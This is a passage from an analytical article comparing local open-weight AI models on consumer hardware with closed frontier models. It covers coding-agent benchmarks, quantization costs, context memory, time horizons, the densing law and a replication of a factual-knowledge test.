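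Mixture of experts makes the split far more practical. gpt-oss-120B reads less than 3 GB per token, so the same desktop could in principle generate about 30 tokens a second. The software can increase the speed further by keeping the parts that every token uses on the card and only the experts in main memory.

In December 2026, Axel Labs ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 748-billion-parameter model, on a computer with a single RTX 4090, according to Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026). The company used the official 510.3 GB files without compressing them further. The card held 22.7 GiB and the computer's main memory held another 468 GiB.

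| Task | Speed once the model began to answer | Wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 18 short writing and coding requests | 43 tokens a second | not given |
| Code for an animated drawing, 6,862 tokens | 79 tokens a second | 4.5 seconds |
| Finding three values in a log of 128,000 tokens | 60 tokens a second | 197 seconds |

It found all three values in the log. These speeds are comfortable for conversation and as fast as an RTX 4090 running Qwen3.8-27B, but an agent that reads long files would spend much of its time waiting.

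The machine used a server processor, though, the AMD EPYC 9534, which reads memory through 12 channels where an ordinary desktop has two. Few people own half a terabyte of RAM either, and the memory shortage has made it harder to buy. Axel Labs gave no figures for cost or power, and others can't repeat the test yet because it has not published its software. It plans to try a cheaper system with older memory. Until someone gets similar speeds on a desktop, offloading mostly helps people with 64 to 128 GB of RAM run models about the size of gpt-oss-120B or DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the small Qwen models have since caught up with those.

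### Whether personal hardware is years behind

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has claimed that personal hardware trails data centres by years, which is true of memory. A 128 GB laptop can barely hold a model the size of GPT-3, from 2020, at 4 bits per parameter. It could not hold GPT-4, from 2023, if the estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters is right. The MacBook Pro's maximum memory has stayed at 128 GB since November 2023, while the largest open-weight models have grown past two trillion parameters.

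Capability has not risen in step with memory. Qwen3.6 27B and Qwen3.8-27B need a seventh of that laptop's memory, yet they trailed the first closed models at their level by about five months, or eight and a half at most. Even if the true gap is twice what public tests show, as the comparison with private benchmarks suggests, the lag for a good gaming card is 10 to 17 months. Brundage's claim would then be roughly right only at the top of that range.

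Phones took 27 to 29 months to match GPT-4 on any broad measure, and even then fell short of it on MMLU. Consumer machines are also limited in how much work they can do. A data centre can run thousands of copies of a model at once, while a gaming card running Qwen3.8-27B writes at most 59 tokens a second for one user, however good the model becomes.

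## Coding agents on a home computer

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program, called a harness, that lets it read and edit files and run commands. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. A software job can take more than a hundred of these steps, while a chat question takes one reply.

On standard coding-agent tests, models that fit on a gaming graphics card have trailed closed models by roughly two to ten months. People who use them on real software report a wider gap, and the gap is also wider on tests with longer tasks.

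### Published scores and the lags they give

In late 2026, owners of a good gaming card mostly choose between four models. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B came out in April, and Qwen3.8-27B followed in August. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters, generates text much faster than the other three. At 4 bits, each takes roughly 15 to 20 GB.

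Developers compare coding agents mainly on three tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and a fix counts if it passes the project's tests. SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks of the same kind, and Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks. Google published no score on any of the three for Gemma 4 31B.

The scores for the home models in the table are Alibaba's, as given in Alibaba's model card for Qwen3.8-27B, in *Qwen3.6-27B opens a smaller, sharper path to coding*, and in AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide's *Does Qwen3.6‑35B‑A3B Really Outclass All AI Coding Models?*

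| Model | Test | Score | First closed model at that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | SWE-bench Verified | 77.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (77.2%) | just under 7 months |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.3% | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (59.3%) | 5 months |
| Qwen3.6 27B | SWE-bench Pro | 53.5% | GPT-5.2, December 2025 (55.6%) | 4 months |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 73.4% | Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 (74.5%) | about 10 months at most |
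| Qwen3.8-27B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0% | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (78.2%), or earlier | at least 6 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B | SWE-bench Pro | 61.7% | a model released between April and June 2026 | 2 to 4 months |

For SWE-bench Verified, a commenter in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on LessWrong, put the best score in August 2025 at 75%, so Sonnet 4.5 was probably the first to reach 77.2%. (Anthropic had reported higher figures for earlier models, but only by making several attempts at each problem and picking the best.)

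The last row is a range because the first closed model to pass 61.7% is harder to identify. In April, Potanin (2026) noted in *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* that the open-weight GLM-5.1 had scored 58.4%, beating GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. By mid-June Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2%.

The SWE-bench Pro lags are the least reliable. Alibaba corrected faulty tasks in the test and ran its own models on the corrected version, but used the score reported by the closed model's developer. Corrected tasks are probably easier to pass, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

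A newer test, DeepSWE, shows a much larger gap. It has 113 original tasks from 91 software projects in five programming languages. A typical task takes an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes (Kim 2026, *NariQ*). The next table also includes the closed models' scores, taken from Qwen's model card for the much larger Qwen3.8-Max.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
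| Qwen3.6 27B | 53.5% | 63.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.7% | 73.0% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 84.6% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 88.8% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | 84.6% | 70.0% |

Qwen3.8-27B is 3 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro and 31 points behind it on DeepSWE. Qwen3.6 27B matched Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro but solved fewer than one in seven DeepSWE tasks.

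Other testers have come close to Alibaba's DeepSWE score. Kim got 39% with the full-precision Qwen3.8-27B, and Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, got 40%. On Terminal-Bench, Kim got 63% and Unsloth 59%, well below Alibaba's 73%, though both ran 82 of the tasks and used a different harness from Alibaba's.

The discrepancy was larger for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the predecessor of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3* (2026), the computer security researcher Edward Schwartz ran it on SWE-bench Verified and got a best result of 46.0%, far enough below the published figures that Schwartz looked for the cause. Many runs had timed out, so a slow set-up may explain part of the shortfall, but home computers are slow too.

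### What happened in a small software business

*Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, June 2026) describes using local models in a company that makes infrastructure software. Ellis bought an RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory, three times as much as the largest gaming card. The card paid for itself in two or three months on work specific to the business.

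Ellis still could not trust the model to work unsupervised. Its worst faults were getting stuck in endless loops and making things up, and both were most noticeable when Ellis compressed it enough to fit a consumer graphics card. The company continued to use Claude and OpenAI's Codex for most of its programming.

Qwen3.6 27B, a local model, scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, so the local model failed twice as often (22.8% of tasks against 11.4%). People online had been calling the local Qwen models nearly as good as Opus because of these scores, but someone who has to check and redo the failures will notice the doubled failure rate more than the 11-point gap.

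Ellis also doubted that the test resembled the company's work. SWE-bench Verified consists of Python problems, and most Python code does one thing at a time. The company writes distributed systems in Go, where many parts of a program run at once and a change in one place can break another far away.

This is one person's experience, with no count of how often the model failed. Potanin's comparison is more systematic but very small. Potanin gave the same prompt to four large open-weight models, one of them in two compressed versions. It asked for an app that runs on the web and lets people create an account and count the kangaroos they see each day. None of the models would fit on a home computer, but the results show that a SWE-bench score can be a poor guide to the finished product.

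- GLM-5.1 had the best published SWE-bench Pro score of the group. Its app would not start, because it depended on an outside login service that the user had to set up first.
- DeepSeek-V3.2's app had its main file in the wrong folder, and once that was fixed it accepted any password.
- Qwen3-Coder-480B kept a single running total instead of a count for each day.
- Kimi K2.5, at 3 bits, came closest to the request. The 4-bit copy did slightly worse.

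Every version also used a pop-up message that does nothing in a web browser, although the prompt had asked for a web app. Potanin ran each model once, so a second attempt might have changed the ranking, and the 3-bit copy probably beat the 4-bit one by luck. But most of the failures came from misreading the request or combining the parts incorrectly, and SWE-bench tests little of either because its tasks start from a working project and end with a patch.

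### Errors over many steps

If a job takes *n* steps and each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing them all is *p* to the power *n*.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Chance of finishing 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95% | 86% |
| 99% | 61% | 22% |
| 95% | 8% | 0.05% |

A model that gets 99% of steps right scores only slightly higher on a single-step test than one that gets 95% right, but it finishes about eight times as many 50-step jobs.

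Real agents do better than this because they can run the code, see an error message and try again. Their success depends on how many mistakes they leave uncorrected. A model that gets 5% of its steps wrong but fixes four out of five of those mistakes leaves 1% of steps wrong, so it finishes 61% of 50-step jobs instead of 8%. Both of Ellis' complaints are about failures to correct mistakes. A model in a loop keeps trying the same thing, and a model that has invented a fact gets no error message that would reveal the mistake.

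*InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight AI models that work with images as well as text on 120 tasks, measuring each task's length by the number of actions in a reference solution. Success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop.

### Running out of memory

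An agent's context fills up with files, test results and its own earlier commands. Kim gives a median of 92,000 tokens for a DeepSWE task. Qwen3.8-27B's cache takes about 65.5 kB per token at 16 bits, so 92,000 tokens need about 6 GB. Adding 17.1 GB for the weights and about 2 GB for the software makes the total just over 25 GB. This fits on a 24 GB card only if the card holds 24 GiB (25.8 GB), and it leaves almost no memory for the screen.

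With its full context of 262,144 tokens, the model would need about 36 GB of memory in total, more than the RTX 5090's 32 GB. Storing the cache at 8 bits would cut that to about 28 GB. Popular AI calls 24 GB workable for agents and 32 GB comfortable, and says 48 GB removes most compromises.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) measured how much a small context hurts a coding agent's performance. Lewis ran a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with eight minutes per attempt, and varied the context size and the set-up. In the ordinary set-up, the run ended when the context was full. In the other, the harness shortened old command output as space ran out and intervened when the model repeated a failing command.

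| Context | Solved, ordinary harness | Solved, harness that shortens old output |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 of 169 | 72 of 169 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 of 169 | 87 of 169 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 of 169 | 101 of 169 |

With the ordinary harness, the model lost more than half of its successes at the smallest context. A better harness recovered about half of that loss with the same model and hardware. Under the tightest limit, Qwen3.8-27B solved 32 tasks with the ordinary harness and 54 with the better one, fewer than the older model. The eight-minute cap is a likely reason, since a dense model generates text more slowly.

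More memory did not help with harder tasks. On FeatureBench, a set of larger programming tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with the full context solved 5 of 183 in each harness Lewis used.

Even when everything fits in memory, models use a long context less well than a short one. *Staying on Task* (2026) tested eight open-weight models, several of them with 30 to 35 billion parameters, and found that accuracy fell as the context grew towards 128,000 tokens. The tests ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so agents that reason may lose less accuracy.

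### What heavy compression costs

A 3-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B scored 96.9% on recent AIME maths exams, against 97.7% for the 16-bit original. On DeepSWE, the copy solved 63% as many tasks as the original. If tool calls were independent, one extra uncorrected mistake in about 325 calls would produce that drop over 150 calls. An increase in errors that small could easily go unnoticed on an exam with short problems.

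Kim collected Unsloth's published results for compressed copies of the model and tested three new copies, called NariQ. The table shows some of the results. GSQ-RCO is a compression method from a research group at IST Austria.

| Copy of Qwen3.8-27B | Bits per parameter | DeepSWE tasks solved, against 16-bit | Terminal-Bench score, against 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | 4.16 | 90% | 94% |
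| Unsloth | 3.80 | 93% | 96% |
| GSQ-RCO | 3.00 | 63% | 87% |
| Unsloth | 2.85 | 72% | 90% |
| Unsloth | 2.50 | 54% | 75% |
| Unsloth | 2.27 | 32% | 69% |
| NariQ | 3.00 | 107% | 102% |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 105% | 96% |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 75% | 84% |

Models quantized to around 4 bits lose little capability, and a 4-bit version from Nvidia solved at least as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. Below about 3 bits, models quantized with the older methods solve at least a quarter fewer tasks.

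Kim blames the way developers tune compressed copies. They usually choose the rounding so that the copy predicts short pieces of web text as well as the original does. NariQ uses recordings of the original model working as an agent, and counts only the tokens that the model wrote itself:

loss = (1 ÷ M) × sum over the M model-written tokens of KL(original's probabilities, copy's probabilities)

KL is the same measure of difference used in distillation. Long file listings and test logs stay in the context but no longer dominate the sum. NariQ also gives more bits to the parts of the model where rounding does the most harm. Tuning on coding alone hurt math performance, and an early 2-bit copy scored only 77% on AIME. Adding general questions to the tuning data raised that to 86%, still well short of the original.

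The 3-bit NariQ copy takes 10.1 GB. By the same calculation as above, a 16 GB card could hold it with about 75,000 tokens of context, which would bring Qwen3.8-27B's full ability to cheaper cards three months after its release. However, Kim's software is so far tuned for only one generation of Nvidia chips. Kim also attempted each DeepSWE task only once, and the 107% score means 47 tasks solved instead of 44, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison with Unsloth's copies is also rough, because Unsloth used a different harness.

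A ternary model goes further, storing every parameter as −1, 0 or +1. Bonsai 2, PrismML's ternary version of Qwen3.8-27B, takes 7.2 GB. In *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, Bartlett (2026) ran it on an RTX 3090, where it wrote 77 tokens a second, compared with 42 for the 4-bit copy. Bartlett then gave both copies 47 messages, with reasoning turned off, and had them choose a tool, a mode and a scope for each. The scope records whether the message refers back to something said earlier.

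The 4-bit copy got the tool, mode and scope all right for 19 messages, and Bonsai 2 did so for 12. The two tied on tools and Bonsai 2 was slightly better on modes, but it got the scope right only 18 times, against 28 for the 4-bit copy. PrismML says that Bonsai 2 keeps 98.2% of the original's score across 14 benchmarks, with reasoning on. Both results can be true, because an average can hide a large drop in one skill. Bartlett's test was small and did not involve an agent doing a job, but an agent that loses track of what a message refers to will struggle in a long session.

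Compression can also change how an agent works with little effect on its score. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique et al., 2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit copies of four older coding models on 115 competition problems. It found no statistically significant loss of accuracy, but even the best model solved only 14% of the problems, so a modest loss would have been hard to detect. At 16 bits, the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 by testing and revising its code. After one kind of 4-bit compression, it solved none without running code and 25 by testing and revising, so being able to run code apparently made up for the damage.

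### Time horizons

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, measures agents by their 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, timed by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR estimates it by giving the agent over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve to its success rate. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded on every attempt at a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

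METR has measured few open-weight models. It found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as autonomous as frontier models from late 2024. As of May 2026, the latest open-weight model on its list is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. Its time horizon of 58 minutes is close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so the lag is about eight and a half months. Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion parameters, so the lag would be longer for models that fit on a gaming card. The list also includes the laptop-sized gpt-oss-120B, but no 2026 model small enough to run at home.

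*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update gives models such as GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model nine months behind the frontier would have a horizon of about 7 hours, and one a year behind about 4 hours. Qwen3.8-27B's index score would imply a horizon of about 7 hours, but its DeepSWE results suggest the true horizon is shorter.

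However, equal ratios between time horizons may not mean equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed METR's data and suggested that going from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one may be quite a small improvement. A lag in months is therefore easier to interpret than a ratio between horizons.

### The case that local models are good enough

Sebastian Raschka's tutorial *Using Local Coding Agents* presents a fully local agent as a real alternative to Codex and Claude Code for many kinds of coding work. The agent can read files, make edits, run commands and check its changes. The user controls the agent, can inspect every part of it, and pays only for hardware and electricity.

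Test results support this for small, well-defined repairs in a project that already has tests. In Lewis' experiment, a 4-bit model solved 60% of such tasks in under eight minutes each, though Lewis included only tasks on which both set-ups produced a result in that time. The same model solved about a third of 316 SWE-bench Pro tasks chosen because they required a lot of reading. A programmer who reads each change before accepting it can discard the failures with little effort.

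Ellis agrees that local models are valuable for some work, including agents that run repeatedly and features built into a product, where per-token charges add up. Some of Ellis' customers also have strict rules about where their data goes. If their code has to stay on site, a local agent may be the only kind they can use, and a model several months behind is still a large improvement over no agent.

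The argument is much weaker for building large new features, or for leaving an agent to work alone for hours. In Lewis' test, a model released in 2026 solved 5 of 183 FeatureBench tasks, and Qwen3.8-27B still fails more than half of the tasks in DeepSWE.

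## Skills that fit in small models and facts that do not

Small models have improved far more on tests of reasoning than on tests of remembered facts. The scores of Google's phone model Gemma 4 E4B suggested this, and the same pattern appears across about a hundred open-weight models. Developers have doubled capability per parameter every few months on tests of reasoning and programming, but a model released in 2026 recalls about as many obscure facts as one of the same size from 2023.

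The short lags in the earlier cases therefore apply mostly to skills. How many facts a home model can supply depends mainly on how much memory its owner can buy, unless the model can search the web.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, compared models by their capability density:

density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same score. MiniCPM-3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, has a density of about 3, so it scores like a reference model of about 12 billion. Meta's first LLaMA models had densities below 0.1, so one with 10 billion parameters would score like a reference model of less than 1 billion.

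The researchers had no reference models of every size, so they estimated effective size in three steps:

1. They trained six small models, with 5 million to 830 million parameters, on different amounts of text. They measured each model's loss on the test questions, which is low when the model gives a high probability to a correct worked answer. They then fitted the formula loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β), where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
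2. Models this small mostly guess on the tests, so they can't show which score goes with which loss. The researchers worked that out from stronger models in the MiniCPM family, and fitted an S-shaped curve.
3. To rate any other model, they took its test score, found the matching loss on the curve, and solved the formula for N with D fixed at one trillion tokens.

The scores came from MMLU, competition maths, a set of logic problems and two sets of short programming tasks. Across 29 open base models, the highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models from February 2023 to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University.

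If density doubles every 3.5 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ 3.5), or about 11, in a year. At that rate, a skill level that takes 400 billion parameters today would take about 37 billion in a year, which fit on a 32 GB gaming card at 4 bits each.

Models have sometimes shrunk faster than the densing law predicts. By Meta's account, Llama 3.3 70B performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B, released less than five months earlier, with about a sixth of the parameters. The law would have predicted a little under half the parameters. The drop was probably larger because the 405B model was far from the densest of its time. Xiao and colleagues say that developers rarely have the data and computing power to train very large models fully, so smaller models can match them sooner than the trend for the densest models implies.

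Most of the gain in density came from more and cleaner training text. Meta trained the first LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Pruning or distilling an existing model usually lowered its density. Of the pruned and distilled models Xiao and colleagues checked, only Google's Gemma 2 9B was denser than the model it came from. They tested only base models, so the result doesn't cover small models that learned to reason after pretraining from text that DeepSeek-R1 generated.

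The doubling time is less certain than its decimal place implies. The largest of the six models used to fit the loss formula had 830 million parameters, so estimating an effective size of 12 billion means extrapolating more than 14-fold. Several of the researchers work for ModelBest or on the MiniCPM models, which are among the densest in the study. They also acknowledge that some developers put test-like material into pretraining, which would make newer models look denser than they are.

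The compute needed to train a model to a given level has also fallen, a trend researchers call catch-up algorithmic progress. The usual estimate for 2012 to 2023 was a threefold fall a year, counting only pretraining. Comparing Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives a much faster fall for 2023 to 2025: 16-fold a year at the median score level and nearly 60-fold in a weighted average. Smaller models account for part of this. Pretraining compute for a dense model is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a model a tenth of the size needs a tenth of the compute to train on the same text. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B overtook Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute. These estimates are very rough, ranging from a twofold fall to a 30,000-fold one at individual score levels.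 Reasoning models also make the fall look steeper because they move some of the compute from training to use.

### A test made of obscure facts

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the AI company Pine AI, wrote 1,400 factual questions to measure the part of a model's ability that developers can't compress (*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, 2026). The questions are divided into seven tiers of 200. In the easiest tier, for example, a model has to name the capital of Portugal. In harder tiers, it has to say when National Pingtung University of Education was founded, or give a little-known computer scientist's field and one paper or co-author.

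Six models of increasing size define the tiers. A question went into tier 4, for instance, if a model with 235 billion parameters answered it correctly and one with 32 billion did not. Tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six answered correctly.

Li first posted the results in April 2026 and later revised them. The revised version drops 89 faulty questions and fits a line to 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

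accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.24

Li doesn't state the 0.24, but it follows from the sizes Li calculates for closed models. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points, compared with 14.7 in the April version.

Going from 1 trillion parameters to 30 billion is a drop of 1.52 factors of ten, which lowers accuracy by about 22 points on the April slope and 24 on the revised one. On the revised line, accuracy falls from 72% to 48%, so the smaller model answers a third fewer questions correctly. Most of the loss is in the middle tiers. In tier 4, each tenfold increase in size adds 30 points, so the gap is about 45 points, while in tier 7 even the largest models get few questions right.

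Li then added each model's release date to the calculation. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), so the true trend could be zero. If the densing law applied to these facts, accuracy would rise by 1.29 points a month, and a 30-billion-parameter model would reach today's trillion-parameter level in about 18 months. At the rate Li measured, it would take about 15 years, or about six years at the rate at the top of the interval.

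Other tests range between the two extremes. Li collected developers' published scores for open-weight models and made the same calculation for four tests.

| Test | Models | Share of the variation in scores that size explains | Gain per year at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 24 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 10 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 7 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 90% | 0.4 points |

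The SimpleQA row is important, even though it covers only ten models, because the way Li built his own test guarantees some link between model size and score. Li sorted the questions by which sizes of model could answer them, and dropped those that a larger model got wrong and a smaller one got right. SimpleQA's questions were not sorted this way, and its scores show the same strong link with size and the same flat trend over time.

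Small models gain 7 points a year on MMLU, which shows that they keep improving on common textbook knowledge. Part of that gain may come from better reasoning or familiarity with the test, but a developer can also choose which facts a small model uses its parameters to store. Microsoft did this when it filtered football results out of Phi-3's training text. Someone who asks mostly ordinary questions will notice a smaller gap than Li's tiers imply.

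### What each kind of home computer can know

The line gives a rough prediction for each kind of hardware. About 90% of models are within a factor of 3.2 of the size their accuracy suggests, or about 8 points of accuracy either way.

| Hardware | Parameters | Predicted accuracy on Li's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 4 billion | 34% |
| Gaming card | 30 billion | 48% |
| 128 GB laptop | 284 billion (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | 63% |
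| Server | 1 trillion | 72% |

One real card-sized model, GLM-4-32B, scored 51%. Among closed models, GPT-5.5 scored 83% and Claude Fable 5 scored 81%.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, scored 62% on this test. Probably no model that fits on a gaming card had matched it by June 2026, when Li's data end, more than three years after OpenAI began selling it. To score 62%, a model that size would have to do as well as a typical model at least six times larger. Only one model that Li names beat that ratio, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that Nvidia had trained further. Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B scored like a model about four times its size, which would put it close to GPT-3.5 Turbo. A 64 GB laptop could run Meta's model, so on facts the laptop lagged GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 16 months.

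These lags may be somewhat overestimated. Li's revised scoring gives no points for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores a few points higher than one that declines to guess. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 62%, which Li attributes to it refusing more often than earlier Claude models. Some recent open models may have lost points in the same way.

The line also strengthens the case for buying a laptop with enough memory to run V4 Flash. V4 Flash beat the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 by only one point on the Intelligence Index, but its extra parameters should be worth about 16 points on facts. All 284 billion of its parameters should count, because Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's total size predicts its knowledge better than the number of parameters it uses for each token. However, the copy that fits on the laptop averages only 2.3 bits per parameter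 and may have lost some of the full model's knowledge.

### What the replication changed

In the LessWrong post *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), Benjamin and Lawrence (usernames Sturb and LawrenceC) reran the analysis from Li's April paper. That paper had attracted attention for estimating the sizes of closed models from their scores, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

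Benjamin and Lawrence found two errors that mattered. In April, a model lost a full point for each wrong answer, so one that guessed a lot could score below zero on a hard tier. According to the paper, such scores stayed negative, but Li's code raised them to zero. This helped small models most because they guess most. Without the floor, the average score of models under 1 billion parameters dropped from about 0.05 to −0.39, while that of models over 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51.

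The other error was in the questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because two researchers or two places shared a name. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica each have one too.

Correcting both errors shrank the estimates for most of the largest models. The table compares them with two open models whose sizes are public.

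| Model | Li's April estimate | Corrected estimate | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | not public |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | not public |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.1 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.4 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 0.7 trillion |

Benjamin and Lawrence take the sixfold drop as a sign that the method can't yet size a closed model, and they don't offer 1.5 trillion as the true size of GPT-5.5. Li agreed in a reply, saying that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days without outside review. Other combinations of scoring rules and calibration models gave Li estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion for GPT-5.5, and Li concluded that "no single point estimate is honest". The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

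The results that matter for home computers held up. Accuracy still rose by around 15 points for each tenfold increase in model size, whether Benjamin and Lawrence used only small models, only large ones, only dense ones or only mixtures of experts. The time trend was no more than 0.4 points a month in either direction in every version, including one without the open models used to set the tiers, while the densing law would have required a rise of about 1.2 points a month.

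The penalty does affect how far behind a small model looks. When each wrong answer loses a point and scores have no floor, the slope nearly doubles, to 28 points per tenfold increase in parameters, and a 30-billion-parameter model trails a trillion-parameter one by about 43 points instead of 22. The larger gap is arguably the fairer measure for someone relying on the answers. Li reports that when Google's smaller Gemma models failed to answer a hard question correctly, 89 to 97% of their responses were wrong answers and the rest were admissions of ignorance. For Anthropic's Claude models, 3 to 28% were wrong answers.

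Li says that these results falsify the densing law. Benjamin and Lawrence disagree. They argue that Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover the recall of rare facts, and that models of a given size have improved a great deal on tests such as HumanEval. Four of the five tests used to establish the law mostly measure reasoning or programming, which supports Benjamin and Lawrence's reading.

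Benjamin and Lawrence also have doubts about the law itself. They object that its reference models are tiny and come from the researchers' own group, that the analysis leaves out obvious confounding factors, and that some of the statistics exaggerate the trend. They question why the law counts parameters rather than training compute, since developers may have used more compute to train small models. That last objection matters for a claim about algorithms but much less for home computers, where the developer has already paid for the training and the owner's memory sets the limit. The exact doubling time is uncertain, but the cases of GPT-4 and o1 show the same direction without relying on reference models.

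### Why facts take up room

A skill is a rule that covers many cases. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a program that stored every product would need about two megabytes. A program that does long multiplication needs a few lines and also works for numbers outside that table. Better training text or methods can let a model learn such rules with fewer parameters.

A university's founding date can't be derived from a rule. If it could be any of about 500 years, recording it takes about 9 bits, because 2^9 is 512, and a better training method can't reduce that. Li cites two estimates of how much a language model can store, about 2 and about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a single date takes three to five parameters. Li also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize every fact in Wikidata, the public database that is the source of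 many of the hard questions.

Those rates also suggest a limit to compression. A copy stored at 2 bits per parameter can't hold more than 2 bits of information per parameter. If a well-trained model stores 3.6 bits per parameter, compressing it that far must erase facts, even if its score on a short reasoning test barely changes.

Models also learn a fact more reliably when the training text states it often. In Li's tests, models gave the right name for well-known places and institutions 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. Thousands of pages mention a famous bridge by name, but few of them give its opening year. A larger model can retain facts that appear only a few times in its training text.

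Longer reasoning recovers little of this missing knowledge. Across 30 models that Li tested with and without reasoning, it added an average of 2.3 points. The gain was largest in the middle tiers, where a model may have partly learned a fact, and disappeared in the hardest tier.

### Looking facts up instead

A model that can search doesn't need to store every fact. Local Deep Research, an open-source program, connects a model running on a home computer to search engines. The model searches, reads the results, and can search again before it answers. According to DEV Community, the program's maintainer reported a score of 95.7% on SimpleQA with Qwen3.6 27B running on one RTX 3090, a 24 GB gaming card. BestHub's *Achieving 95% SimpleQA Accuracy on a Single RTX 3090* gives a similar figure and says the program can use more than ten search services, including Google and the medical database PubMed.

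Small models fall behind on SimpleQA almost in proportion to the logarithm of their size, so a 27-billion-parameter model's score of 95.7% means that search made up nearly all of the deficit. But the person who ran the test also maintains the program. SimpleQA has been public since 2024, so some of the pages a search engine finds may quote its questions and answers. Each question also has one short answer that a web page is likely to state outright, which makes it about the easiest kind of question to answer with a search tool.

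Search also removes some of the advantages of running a model at home, because it requires an internet connection and sends the model's queries to search engines. The text it finds needs little extra cache memory for a model such as Qwen3.8-27B, but reading that text can be slow on a laptop. At the speed Willison's older MacBook read prompts with Llama 3.3 70B, 20,000 tokens of web pages would take nearly seven minutes.

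Search is harder to rely on when the user hasn't asked a factual question. A user who describes a symptom or a business plan needs the model to recognize that some rare condition or obscure regulation applies, and a model that has never stored that fact may not search for it. A program can make a model search before every answer, which helps with direct questions, but the model still has to know what to search for. A larger model can use the same search tools and will probably write better queries.

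This problem affects coding less, because the project's own files contain many of the facts an agent needs, and error messages point to some of the rest. That probably helps explain why coding agents running on a gaming graphics card can trail closed models by only months on the standard tests, even though their models may still contain less factual knowledge than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

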